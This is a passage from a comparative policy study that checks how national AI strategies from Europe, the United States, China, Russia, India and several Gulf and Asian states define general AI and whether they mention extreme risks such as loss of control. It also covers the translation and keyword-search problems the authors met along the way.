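The Estonian taskforce called practical AI applications "kratts", after a servant creature in the country's folklore. At first it used the word for fully automatic systems in both the narrow and the strong sense. While working on the report, it decided that Estonia should begin with narrow AI because strong AI solutions "do not exist yet", which described the situation in 2019. The taskforce's chair, Siim Sikkut, came closer to a forecast in the foreword, where he wrote that machines able to think for themselves were "still a way off", let alone machines with feelings or consciousness. His remark, like the British one about a system that "wakes up", confuses a machine's abilities with its inner life.

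None of this appears in the strategy that followed. *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (Government of the Republic of Estonia, 2019), which the cabinet adopted on 25 July 2019, is mostly a table of tasks, each with a responsible agency, a deadline and a budget. The tasks include training for officials, data audits, grants for companies and a master's programme in data science. The government planned to spend at least €10 million over the three years. The strategy never defines AI, so it has no natural place to mention strong AI.

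Estonia counts as having no mention because the tally includes only text that a government adopted. One could argue that its strategy inherits the expert taskforce's decision to leave strong AI for later, since the government presents the strategy as a plan for carrying out the taskforce's recommendations. But referring to a report doesn't mean adopting every sentence of it. The search did not cover the strategy's successor for 2022–2023, which the OECD's policy catalogue lists as *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025).

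In Spain, the research strategy that came before the national AI strategy was much bolder. The Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades (the science ministry) launched the *Estrategia Española de I+D+I en Inteligencia Artificial* on 4 March 2019. AI Watch, a European Commission project that monitors AI, quotes the document's definition of AI in English. In it, the ministry acknowledges that current AI concentrates on specific tasks but maintains that for researchers "general AI remains the major objective to be achieved".

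This is the only stated ambition to build general AI that the search found in these countries. It doesn't count because it comes from a research plan rather than a strategy for the whole economy. The goal is also more modest than it sounds, since the ministry describes it as "an ecosystem with intelligent multitasking systems".

Spain's national strategy, the *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Government of Spain, 2020), came out twenty months later. It builds on the research strategy and cites it by name, but the introduction, the objectives and the start of the research chapter don't mention general AI. It also replaces the old definition with one from the European Commission's circle of experts. The footnote for the new definition links to the AI Watch report, which also contains the old Spanish definition and the sentence about general AI.

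It isn't clear why the government dropped the sentence. The government presents the national strategy as part of a shared commitment with its European partners, so it may have wanted to use the same wording as they did. A goal for researchers may also have seemed out of place in a plan about companies, public services and jobs.

Spain's strategy is also hard to search, because text copied from the government's PDF has stray spaces inside many words. "Inteligencia", for example, comes out as "inte l igenc ia", so a search for "inteligencia artificial general" could return nothing even if the phrase were there. Searches can also return irrelevant matches. The government proposes "plataformas de propósito general" in AI, but these are shared collections of data, algorithms and language resources for researchers and small firms, unrelated to general AI.

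France is unclassified until someone checks the strategy its government released alongside Cédric Villani's report, which the search didn't cover. AI Watch lists the report itself as a national strategy, as AiLab did. In the report, Villani describes AI as a programme that aims "to understand and reproduce human cognition", which would arguably be a mention of general AI if it had come from the government.

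### Passages about human control

No European text in the search warns of loss of control, but a few passages come near enough to need a decision.

Among the adopted strategies, Norway's comes closest to mentioning loss of control. In the foreword, Nikolai Astrup, the minister of digitalisation, asks what happens when autonomous systems "make decisions which we disagree with" and which, in the worst case, cause harm. This doesn't count as a mention of loss of control because he doesn't say that people might be unable to reverse those decisions. The principles he recommends are transparency, explainability and cautious testing, which suit a system that makes mistakes but that its owners can still switch off.

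*Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland from 2020*, adopted by Poland's Council of Ministers on 28 December 2020, refers to "the paradigm of human individual sovereignty over AI" in an appendix on the country's "AI ecosystem". Another entry in the appendix commits Poland to opposing legal personality for AI systems. The policy doesn't describe anyone losing this sovereignty or explain how that might happen, though the phrase could be read as a response to the fear that machines might one day rule people. The entry on legal personality is listed with intellectual property and liability for damage, which suggests that the government's concern was who pays when an AI system causes harm.

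Another passage in the Polish introduction could mislead a hurried reader. The government predicts that robots or "multifunctional systems" will do much of the work in future "with minimal human intervention", and gives the example of a factory that needs five operators where it once employed 500 people. The tally leaves this passage out because it is a forecast about jobs.

According to Spain's strategy, an exponential leap has set off an "irreversible" expansion of AI through the economy and society, based on autonomous systems that can learn and set their own patterns of action. This sounds a little like "passive" loss of control.

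The Spanish government presents the expansion as a fact, though, and mostly as an opportunity. The word "irreversible" refers to the spread of the technology, and one could say the same about electricity. In the prologue, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez calls for "mecanismos de control" to protect values and rights when algorithms manage data. He is asking for ordinary oversight and doesn't suggest that it might become impossible. The tally excludes both passages, although the one on irreversible expansion is a closer call than anything in the Polish text.

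The most vivid line comes from Estonia. Sikkut writes in the taskforce's foreword that Estonia must use AI responsibly so that kratts "won't harm us if left unattended", as they do in folklore. The line isn't counted because it isn't in the strategy itself, and it wouldn't have met the test for loss of control if it had been. Although the image suits a machine that gets out of hand, the line literally warns against neglect, and an owner who neglects a machine can usually go back and attend to it.

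Norway and Poland also left defence out of their strategies, and Poland left out national security as well. Sections on these subjects are among the more likely places for a warning about catastrophe, such as an accident with autonomous weapons, so the lack of such warnings is partly due to which ministries' work the strategies covered.

### Borrowed definitions

Many of these governments took their definition of AI from the same few international bodies. In April 2018 the European Commission defined AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting, "with some degree of autonomy", to achieve specific goals. Estonia's AI Taskforce closely paraphrased this definition. In 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission produced a longer version, which describes systems that perceive their surroundings, interpret data and choose the best action to reach a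 given goal. Norway adopted a shortened form of this version, and Spain translated it nearly in full. Poland used the OECD's definition, which also describes a machine that pursues set goals, by making predictions, recommendations or decisions.

The Danish, Norwegian and Spanish strategies all borrow the detail that AI systems can adapt by observing how their earlier actions affected their environment. Denmark's ministries credit their definition of AI to the OECD and the Commission.

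None of these definitions depends on how many kinds of task a system can do. A thermostat with a learning algorithm might fit them, and so would a machine that could do everything a person can. A government could therefore copy one into its strategy without considering general AI, as Spain and Poland apparently did. Germany wrote its own definition based on the distinction between strong and weak AI, so it had to choose between the two.

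Six texts, five of them only partly searched, are too few to show that the common definitions pushed general AI out of the strategies. The dates seem to fit that explanation, since Germany's text is from 2018 and Denmark's is from early 2019, while the Spanish and Polish texts, which have no known mention of general AI, are from the last two months of 2020. But Norway borrowed the expert group's definition in January 2020 and still added five sentences on AGI, and Estonia's strategy has no definition and no mention. Britain's strategy, from 2021, contains the most about AGI.

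The strategies are more consistent in where they mention general AI. The German, Danish and Norwegian strategies mention it within the first ten pages, where they introduce the technology. Britain's government also raised it near the front, but returned to it in the chapter on governing AI, where it had to say what it would do, which defining the term does not require.

AI Watch's map of the field classifies general AI in a similar way. Its keyword list has one section on ethics, with terms such as fairness, privacy and safety, and another on the "philosophy of AI", which includes "artificial general intelligence", "strong artificial intelligence" and their narrow counterparts. That was a sensible way to sort academic vocabulary, but it suggests that in 2020 the Commission's researchers saw general AI more as a conceptual question than a safety problem.

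### Why quoted definitions can't fill the gaps

There is second-hand evidence for some of the ten unclassified countries. AI Watch quotes the Swedish government's definition of AI as "intelligence demonstrated by machines". *National AI Strategies in the Nordic Countries*, an overview from the Nordic research funder NordForsk, dates Sweden's strategy to May 2018 and describes it as setting a general direction. The Finnish definition, from a steering group's 2017 report, describes systems that learn and decide "in almost the same manner as people". That phrase is about how existing technology makes decisions, not how many kinds of task it can handle, so it does not refer to general AI, although it sounds as if it does.

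This evidence is not enough to record Sweden and Finland as "no mention", because the German and Danish entries in the same collection leave out relevant passages. AI Watch quotes the German explanation of strong and weak AI but stops just before the government opts for the weak approach. For Denmark, it quotes only the box that defines AI and omits the government's remarks about human-level reasoning directly below it, so a reader could not tell from the quotation that the strategy mentions general AI.

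## What did the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea say?

Russia's 2019 strategy made the creation of general AI an aim of basic research. The search found no European strategy with this aim. China's government listed general AI among research topics in 2017, in a single phrase that could also mean something else. The order used as the US entry doesn't mention general AI, and none of the three texts warns of an extreme risk. The search did not cover the Japanese and South Korean strategies.

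| Country | Text used in the tally | General AI | Extreme risk | Kind of mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | executive order, February 2019 | no mention | no mention | none |
| China | development plan, July 2017 | one phrase, somewhat ambiguous | no mention, but a close call | ambition |
| Russia | presidential decree, October 2019 | three passages | no mention | ambition |
| Japan | strategy of June 2019 | not searched | not searched | unclassified |
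| South Korea | strategy of 2019 | not searched | not searched | unclassified |

### The United States: an order and a research plan

The United States had no single national AI strategy between 2017 and 2022. The government set its policy through several documents with different purposes, two of which could each be considered a strategy. President Trump signed the first, the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on 11 February 2019. Four months later, the National Science & Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, published the second, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019).

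The tally uses the order, in which Trump describes his American AI Initiative as "a coordinated Federal Government strategy" and tells agencies to fund research, share data and computing power, support technical standards, train workers and make room for AI in their regulations. The order covers the economy broadly enough to fit the definition, and the AI Index also treated the initiative as the American strategy.

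Trump's order does not mention general AI, superintelligence or extreme risk. The dangers he names are that "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" might acquire American technology and that "malicious actors" might attack AI systems. He mentions "safe testing and deployment" only to say that the government should reduce the barriers to it. The order also defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which describes a budget rather than a technology and gives no reason to distinguish narrow AI from general AI.

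As part of the initiative, Trump asked for an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI. He allowed officials to classify it "in full or in part", so some or all of it may never be searchable.

The research plan would give a different result. Its table of contents lists "Pursuing research on general-purpose artificial intelligence" and "Fostering research on human-like AI". "General-purpose" doesn't count as a mention by itself, but next to "human-like" it very probably means general AI, and "pursuing" suggests an ambition. The search covered only the plan's opening pages, so this reading is provisional.

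Another heading, under the strategy for safe and secure AI, is "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It suggests a research commitment, but the heading alone doesn't show whether the council had an extreme risk in mind.

Without the research plan, the United States counts as mentioning neither general AI nor extreme risk. If the plan were used instead of the order, the country would almost certainly count as mentioning general AI, and possibly extreme risk too.

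There are decent arguments for including the plan. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, notes that policy circles usually treat its first edition (2016) as the first statement of American AI strategy. The National Science & Technology Council says that other countries "have issued their own versions of this plan". *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024), a comparison of 14 leading countries, uses the 2019 edition as the US strategy without comment.

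But the council also states that the update is, "by design, solely concerned with" research priorities and doesn't recommend policy on how anyone should govern or deploy AI. The tally therefore excludes it as a research plan, just as it excludes Spain's research strategy, despite that strategy's bold sentence about general AI. Canada's four paragraphs were also mostly about research, but the tally includes them because Canada's government called them a national strategy and had nothing broader, whereas the American government had the order.

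### One phrase in the Chinese plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its AI plan on 8 July 2017 and made it public on 20 July. We searched the whole Chinese text, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), and compared the relevant passages with DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), a translation by four specialists on China and technology.

| Chinese term | Meaning | Result |
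|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | general AI | once, in a list of research topics |
| 强人工智能 | strong AI | more than ten matches, all false |
| 超级智能 | superintelligence | one match, false |
| 失控 | loss of control | none |

The plan never uses the term "strong AI". The false matches arise because Chinese is written without spaces between words and the verb 加强, "to strengthen", ends in the character 强, "strong". Whenever the State Council writes about strengthening AI research, standards or training, the characters for "strong AI" therefore appear in a row, and a string search counts them as a match. The match for "superintelligence" is a similar accident in a phrase about large-scale computing facilities.

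The only real match is in a box listing eight fields of basic theory. The first field, "big data intelligence", covers methods that combine data with knowledge, ways of making decisions with incomplete information, and 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which translates fairly literally as "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI".

DigiChina has "data-driven common AI data models and theories" instead. Anyone who searches the translation for "general AI" or "AGI" will miss the passage, and a person reading every line would probably miss it too, since "common AI" doesn't suggest a machine as versatile as a human being. ("Data models" is a slip, because 数学 means "mathematical".)

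The translators' error is partly excusable because the Chinese phrase is ambiguous. The word 通用 means "general-purpose" or "in common use", and the State Council also applies it to computer chips and software. Here it could modify "AI", meaning general AI, or "mathematical models", meaning all-purpose models for ordinary AI. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the two readings look the same on the page.

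The first reading is more likely. 通用人工智能 is the usual Chinese term for AGI, and the word order also supports reading the phrase as general AI. Three items later in the same box, the State Council lists general computing paradigms for swarm intelligence, placing 通用 ("general") after the name of the field and directly before "computing paradigms". It would presumably have used the same order if it had meant general models of AI. The tally therefore includes the phrase as a mention of general AI, though this classification is less certain than that of any other mention so far.

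General AI appears in the plan as a research topic, so it belongs under "ambition", but only weakly. It isn't among the plan's targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030. By 2030, the State Council wants major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and a position as the world's main centre of AI innovation. Nothing in the plan indicates that the State Council expected general AI to help achieve these goals.

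About a page earlier, the State Council calls for "hybrid enhanced" intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", in DigiChina's wording. This doesn't count as a separate mention, because the hybrid combines machines with people, and the corresponding item in the box specifies research with "the human in the loop". People and machines together can exceed human levels without superintelligence, as a person with a calculator already does at arithmetic. The line does fit a government with large ambitions for AI.

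### "Controllable" development and "robot alienation"

The State Council devotes a paragraph of the plan's introduction to uncertainty, calling AI a disruptive technology that may change the structure of employment, strain law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It expects AI to have far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. It wants officials to take safety risks seriously, prevent them in advance and ensure "the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

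The list is serious for 2017 and longer than any in Canada's strategy or the American order. But every item is a kind of social or political disruption that the tally leaves out. The State Council doesn't describe a catastrophe or suggest that a machine might act against its operators.

"Controllable" (可控) is the word most likely to be misread as a warning that people could lose the ability to stop an AI system, since a call for controllable AI can seem to imply that AI could become uncontrollable. The State Council applies the word to AI's development and its applications. The phrase "secure and controllable" has a long history in Chinese technology policy, where it often means technology that doesn't leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers. It may also mean that the state should stay in charge of an industry.

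In a section on supervision, the State Council promised a monitoring and early-warning mechanism, closer tracking of technical progress, and tests of AI systems for risk, uncertainty and interpretability. It wanted China to be able to assess and control AI safety by 2025. Some of these measures resemble Britain's later "horizon scanning", but the State Council's stated concerns were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

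The English translation is also hard to interpret because Chinese has one word, 安全, for both safety and security. The translators render 安全监管 as "safety supervision" in one section and "security supervision" in another. Both choices can be defended, but the first suggests concern about accidents and the second suggests concern about spies or hackers. A count of "AI safety" in the English text would therefore partly reflect the translators' word choices.

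The phrase 机器人异化, "robot alienation", is the closest the document comes to mentioning an extreme risk. It appears in the section on law and ethics, where the State Council promises to take part in the global governance of AI and to strengthen research on major shared problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision.

The State Council doesn't explain the term 异化, the standard Chinese translation of Karl Marx's "alienation", in which the things people make become an alien power over them. The term can also mean turning into something strange or hostile. On that reading, the State Council was worried about robots that turn against their makers, and its promise of research would put China in the same category as Britain, "risk with a commitment to act". The term could equally refer to people becoming estranged from their work, or from each other, as robots spread.

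The tally doesn't count China's two-word phrase, because an undefined noun is too little to show a fear of losing control. This is the closest call among the five countries. Readers who prefer the darker interpretation would move China from no mention of extreme risk to the strongest category, though it would be odd to do so on the basis of two words.

### Russia orders research on strong AI

Russia's text is much easier to classify. President Vladimir Putin approved a national strategy up to 2030 by decree on 10 October 2019. The search used an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The key passages were checked against the Russian text, the President of the Russian Federation's *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019),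 in a copy that a legal database saved in December 2022. That copy predates Putin's decree of February 2024, which made around 40 pages of changes, according to the state news agency TASS.

General AI appears in three places. In paragraph 9, the government contrasts weak AI, which can solve only "highly specialized problems", with strong AI, which can, "like a person", solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. The government says that creating strong AI is a complex problem that will need the natural sciences, engineering, social studies and the humanities. So far this resembles the German and Norwegian definitions.

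Paragraph 30 goes further. Basic research "must be aimed at" fundamentally new results, "including the creation of artificial general intelligence (strong artificial intelligence)". The government then lists three research priorities:

- algorithms that imitate biological decision-making, including collective systems such as a bee swarm or an anthill
- systems that teach themselves and adapt to new objectives
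- systems that can break a difficult task into parts and put together a solution without help

The remaining passage is in paragraph 5, which defines "prospective" AI techniques as ones meant to create fundamentally new products, including techniques for developing strong AI. In paragraph 31, the government promises continuous support for basic research to secure Russia's leadership in creating and using these techniques. So the Russian government wanted to lead the world in a group of methods that includes those for building general AI.

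That is plainly an ambition, and the firmest in any national strategy searched so far, but the strategy commits less to it than the wording suggests. It doesn't set aside money for strong AI or give a date for achieving it, and the government planned to rely mainly on existing ways of funding research. By 2024 the government would judge its research programme by numbers of scientific articles and citations, registered inventions or similar results, and practical applications, all of which could improve without any progress towards general AI.

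The strategy also links strong AI to a kind of risk in the last sentence of paragraph 9. Solving the problem may bring positive changes, but also "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that accompany the development of AI. This is the only sentence in the three texts that connects general AI with harm.

The harm described comes from changes in society and technology, not from anything the machine itself might do. The government doesn't say how bad the consequences could be. The sentence could refer to unemployment or almost any other problem that follows a new technology, so it isn't a mention of extreme risk.

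Several other passages are near misses:

- One of the strategy's basic principles bans the use of AI to harm people intentionally and calls for "prevention and minimization" of the risks from using AI. The government doesn't link this principle to strong AI.
- The government wants to let AI systems take some decisions for public authorities, but not decisions that might infringe people's rights, and not in functions that protect the public or the state. This is a sensible limit on handing over decisions. It isn't a warning that people might be unable to take them back.
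- Officials must describe "the risks associated with the implementation of this Strategy". These are the risks of a government plan going wrong, such as delays, and a keyword search for "risk" would pick them up anyway.
- Researchers must forecast the development of AI and its social and ethical aspects, and officials must take their forecasts into account. This could have led to work on extreme risk, but the strategy doesn't ask for any.

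On human control, the government worries that people will stop machines they don't understand, which is almost the opposite of worrying that they will be unable to. In paragraph 8, it points out that neural networks are very hard to interpret, so people may doubt their results and overrule them. It presents this as a reason for low trust in AI and a possible obstacle to its development.

Unlike China's strategy, Russia's is easier to search in translation than in the original. The Russian term is универсальный (сильный) искусственный интеллект, literally "universal (strong) artificial intelligence". CSET translates "universal artificial intelligence" as "artificial general intelligence", which is fair because paragraph 9 describes a system with human versatility. Searching the Russian text for общий, the literal translation of "general", finds only a remark about the "general" usefulness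 of AI across the economy.

Even a search for сильный искусственный интеллект, "strong AI", would fail, because in all three passages the words have different endings from the dictionary form and a closing bracket separates "strong" from "artificial". Searching for the stem универсальн and reading the results avoids both problems.

### Japan and South Korea

For both countries, the lists compared earlier differ on which document is the national strategy. The tally uses each country's 2019 text because it was a full national strategy and the later of the main candidates.

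Japan's strategy is *AI for Everyone: People, Industries, Regions, and Governments*, which Tjondronegoro dates to June 2019 and lists as 74 pages long. South Korea's is the 62-page *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* from its Ministry of Science and ICT. The search did not cover these two documents or Japan's 2017 strategy, so both countries are excluded from the denominator until someone reads the texts.

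Tjondronegoro's comparison can't replace that reading. It groups Japan with India as countries that want AI "for all/everyone", and its themes are education, partnership, infrastructure and community. Either strategy could easily contain a sentence on general AI that wouldn't affect such a broad summary.

The search should use the original languages. The English version of Japan's strategy is labelled "Tentative Translation". The usual terms for AGI in Japanese and Korean contain 汎用 and 범용, which are also everyday words for "general-purpose", so they could cause the same confusion as the Chinese 通用.

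### Why ambition needs its own category

The Russian and British texts show that the two governments wanted quite different things. A tally that recorded only whether a government mentioned general AI would put them in the same category.

| | Russia, 2019 | United Kingdom, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Times the term appears | three, in English translation | in five sentences |
| What general AI is to the government | a result that basic research must aim for | a possibility to watch and take seriously |
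| Danger named | unspecified "negative consequences" of social and technological change | "non-aligned" AGI and catastrophic risks |
| Promised action | support for research towards it | an assessment of long-term risks and work on preventing catastrophes |

Counting the English keyword "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI" would give Britain a score of five, Russia three and China zero. These scores would be a misleading measure of concern about AI. Russia would appear more than half as worried as Britain, even though its score comes from an instruction to build the technology that worried Britain. China would appear to have no interest because of one translation choice. Germany would also get a point, although it mentioned strong AI only to exclude it.

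The contrast between Russia and Britain isn't perfect. The British government never argued that nobody should build AGI, and its aim of steering AI in a "human-aligned direction" is compatible with building it. The Russian government acknowledged that strong AI might have bad effects. A government can both want and fear general AI, as governments have with nuclear power. The American research plan may be an example, since it has headings on both human-like AI and long-term safety.

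An ambition to develop general AI also matters to people who worry about extreme risk, because some of them see such research as the source of the danger. When the White House science office asked for advice on updating the American research plan, the first of 15 proposals in CSET's *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* urged the government to be careful with long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. CSET was reacting to a goal, and classifying such goals as "awareness of AGI risk" would have reversed their meaning.

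A stated ambition to create general AI may not reflect a government's real plans. The Stimson Center describes national AI plans as often "performative" and partly addressed to other countries. Declaring such an ambition is an easy way to look like a scientific power, which may partly explain Russia's, since it had neither a budget nor a deadline. China's is harder to explain as a show for foreigners, because the State Council put it in a technical box where the translators didn't recognise it.

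## What did strategies in the rest of the world say?

Of the four strategies searched in this group, only India's mentions general AI. Its 2018 paper defines general AI and superintelligence and proposes research on general AI. The strategies of Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia mention neither general AI nor extreme risk, although the Singaporean and Emirati texts contain some vague sentences that come close to doing so.

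The tally has twelve countries in this group. It excludes Turkey (2021), Egypt (2021), Mauritius (2018), Brazil (2021), Chile (2021), Colombia (2019), Australia (2021) and Indonesia (2020) from the denominator because the search did not cover their strategies. It therefore has no result for any country in Latin America or Africa. The years given for these eight strategies are unconfirmed, as is whether each government adopted its text.

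The search covered all of the Singaporean, Emirati and Saudi texts. For India, it covered the chapters on definitions, research and ethics, but not most of the material on particular industries.

| Country | Text used in the tally | Did the government adopt it? | General AI | Extreme risk | Kind of mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | discussion paper, June 2018 | not formally | defined, and proposed as a research topic | none found | definition and ambition |
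| Singapore | strategy, November 2019 | yes | no mention | no mention, but a close call | none |
| UAE | strategy to 2031, undated | yes | no mention | no mention, but a close call | none |
| Saudi Arabia | strategy, October 2020 | yes | no mention | no mention | none |

### Is India's paper a strategy?

In its budget for 2018–19, the Indian government told its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to set up a national programme on AI. NITI Aayog responded with the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, dates the strategy to 4 June and describes it as a discussion paper.

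In the introduction, NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, gives the paper a more modest aim than its title suggests, which is to "lay the ground work" for a national strategy. He explains that it deliberately leaves out costs and details of execution because these need wider consultation first.

Strictly speaking, India's document isn't a strategy that the government adopted. The tally includes it because a government body wrote it on a minister's instructions and called it a national strategy. This is a generous reading, like the one applied to Canada's strategy. A stricter reading would exclude India, removing one mention of general AI and one country from the denominator.

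### What India concluded from its definitions

NITI Aayog defines general AI in a technical primer near the front of its paper, much as the German and Norwegian governments did in theirs. But it separates two distinctions that most policy writers treat as one. It uses "weak" and "strong" for whether a machine has a conscious mind, and "narrow" and "general" for how many tasks it can do. Its example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but couldn't have played tic-tac-toe.

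NITI Aayog's definition of general AI is rather loose, covering any AI that people can use for "a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments", which arguably describes today's chatbots. But NITI Aayog clearly meant something more advanced, since it adds that such a system would be much closer to human intelligence and that most experts thought it was a long way off.

It then defines superintelligence as general and strong AI that surpasses human intelligence, "if it ever does". The search found the word "superintelligence" in no other strategy. The discussion may not be mainly the government's own work, because the diagram comparing narrow and general AI comes from the consulting firm Accenture, which NITI Aayog thanks for its help in producing the paper.

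NITI Aayog argues that current AI can do only the tasks it has been trained to do and is "many years from achieving human like consciousness". It concludes that India should treat AI as an addition to existing work, an approach it calls "AI + X". For example, AI could improve the choice of route when driving, or help a farmer decide when and how to sow seeds.

This is sensible advice for 2018, but it's about how to use AI, not about what general AI might do. It also confuses ability with consciousness, a mistake the primer had avoided. The tally doesn't count the passage as an exclusion because NITI Aayog returns to general AI in its research plans.

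Those plans include general AI twice:

- NITI Aayog proposes national centres for basic research and suggests seven subjects for them, including robotics, explainable AI and "General AI". Each centre might receive 500 million to 1 billion rupees and could choose its own subjects, so it's possible that none would have chosen general AI.
- It also wants India to lead an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The psychologist Gary Marcus had suggested such a laboratory in 2017. General AI comes first in NITI Aayog's list of five possible topics.

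These proposals count as an ambition, clearer than China's ambiguous phrase but much weaker than Russia's instruction to its researchers. The table of recommended government actions at the end of the paper includes the centres and the laboratory but doesn't mention general AI.

### India came close to the subject of AGI safety

NITI Aayog refers to OpenAI twice. It praises the company for making a start on international collaboration and describes its mission as finding "the path to safe artificial general intelligence". Later it suggests that ethics councils at the research centres could define standard practice "on the lines of OpenAI charter". That charter, which OpenAI had published two months earlier, is mostly about how to develop AGI safely.

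Neither reference counts as a mention of extreme risk. The word "safe" implies that AGI could be unsafe, but NITI Aayog doesn't describe any danger from it. The councils could have copied the charter's format while dealing only with biased data.

NITI Aayog's own ideas about safety are quite different. It wants AI failures to be investigated the way airlines investigate crashes, by finding the component that failed and preventing a repeat. It also suggests that courts should reject lawsuits that rest only on "a fear of future damages". Both ideas suit faulty products but are not much use against an extreme risk, because the airline method requires an accident that people can survive and learn from.

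NITI Aayog opens its ethics chapter by calling AI a "tipping point" and observing that people have never depended so deeply on machines for decisions. It then discusses bias, privacy and legal responsibility. It doesn't suggest that people might be unable to end that dependence, though the opening could be mistaken for a warning about loss of control.

### "Still very much under human control"

The UAE launched its first AI strategy in October 2017, according to the UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The tally uses the fuller text that followed, the government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. *Mohammed bin Rashid*, a Dubai Media Incorporated news report, confirms that the UAE Cabinet adopted it. The strategy text is undated, but officials probably wrote most of it in late 2018, because it describes a 2018 summer camp as finished and a 2019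 summit as still to come.

Three passages are hard to classify. In the first, the UAE Government complains that discussions of AI policy can easily turn into "abstract or implausible science fiction". It may well have meant superintelligent machines, which would make this a dismissal. But it doesn't say which idea it finds implausible, whereas the British remark about science fiction was explicitly about AGI.

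The next passage is harder to classify. The government notes that public debates are often about whether AI could "take over important human decisions", such as whether to go to war or who receives medicine. It then reassures readers that there is time to shape the future, because "the actions we take today are still very much under human control".

The word "still" suggests that this could change. If so, the government was warning of passive loss of control, and its promise to look for unintended consequences in advance might count as a commitment to act. The tally excludes the passage because it refers to control over people's actions today, not over AI systems, and because the government never describes a future in which that control is gone. Classifying it as "risk noted" would also be reasonable.

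Near the end of the strategy, the government assigns its council on AI and blockchain to review laws, best practice and "global risks from AI". It also wants to help France create an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The strategy doesn't specify which global risks the council should review, and the nearby text is about data management, ethics, cyberwarfare and the vulnerability of industries that depend on software. Like China's undefined "robot alienation", the phrase is too vague to count as a commitment on catastrophic risk.

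### Singapore's "long-term impact"

Singapore's government announced its strategy on 19 November 2019, according to the digital ministry's notice *Singapore Sets Sights To Be A Global Hub* (MDDI, 2019). Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which has a foreword by Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong, promises to study "the systemic risks and long-term impact of AI" and develop possible solutions, with help from sociologists, ethicists, economists and lawyers as well as engineers.

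This wording closely resembles the British promise to assess "long term AI safety and risks", but the projects listed under it show that Singapore meant something else. One research centre would work with a think tank and an AI company on AI's effects on jobs. Another, at Singapore Management University, would explore "longer-term issues as AI becomes more pervasive".

The strategy also sets out the second centre's research agenda for its first five years, with funding of 4.5 million Singapore dollars. The agenda covers public attitudes to AI, data protection, intellectual property, trade, self-driving vehicles, dispute resolution and finance. None of these topics is an extreme risk, so the promise doesn't count as addressing one.

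Smart Nation Singapore also warns against "the dilution of our societal and institutional responsibilities" as people use AI to automate more decisions. This concern overlaps with passive loss of control, but it is about officials and companies blaming a machine for choices they should answer for, which can happen even when they are able to switch the machine off.

Readers could mistake two passages in the strategy for references to general AI. The government calls AI a "general purpose technology", meaning that people can apply it in any field. It also describes a research programme on AI that would "learn like humans". The programme aims for robots to learn from instruction and demonstration and to understand speech, gestures and touch, which doesn't require a machine with the full range of human abilities.

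### What the silent strategies worried about

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) launched its strategy on 21 October 2020, according to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia rolls out national strategy for data, artificial intelligence* (2020). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired the authority, so the strategy was almost certainly official policy.

SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) lists the problems that AI might cause only once, in parentheses: "data protection, automation, cybersecurity". It later promises privacy rules for the release of government data. It also predicts that AI will disrupt the labour market, and includes a plan to train about 40% of the workforce in basic data and AI skills by 2030.

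The UAE's strategy has much more on jobs. The government cites an estimate that automation could affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administrative services, about 125,000 of them held by Emiratis. About 70% of employed citizens worked in the public sector, and in a 2016 survey, 54% of Emirati workers described an administrative post as their ideal future role. The government warns that such posts may not exist.

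Singapore's strategy pays more attention to privacy and fairness. In his foreword, Lee calls for protection against cyberattacks and breaches of privacy. The strategy also describes Veritas, a project in which the country's central bank would help financial firms check their AI systems against principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. India's strategy discusses bias in the most detail of the four texts. NITI Aayog points out that existing data can contain old prejudices, but argues that algorithms may be less biased than people.

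The governments also worried about depending on foreign technology, mainly for economic reasons. The UAE wanted its own start-ups so that it wouldn't be "reliant on adapting imported ideas and products". SDAIA hoped that Saudi Arabia would become an exporter of AI after 2030. Neither strategy discusses what a country should do if an imported system turns out to be dangerous and only its foreign developer can fix it.

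### Why might a country that imports AI leave out extreme risk?

A government that buys most of its AI from abroad may have more urgent problems than general AI. The first phase of SDAIA's plan is to address Saudi Arabia's "urgent needs". The UAE Government lists high rates of obesity, heart disease and traffic deaths, as well as poor air quality and poor results in education. Officials facing such problems may understandably have little interest in technology that might not exist for decades.

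But the four texts don't fit this explanation very well. India was much poorer than the other three countries and had the most severe development needs. NITI Aayog reports only 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, against a recommended minimum of one. Yet India's text is the only one that discusses general AI.

A shortage of experts is another possible reason, since a small ministry may have nobody who follows research on AI safety. The UAE's strategy includes a chart of full-time researchers as a share of the population, which gives a rough idea of the differences:

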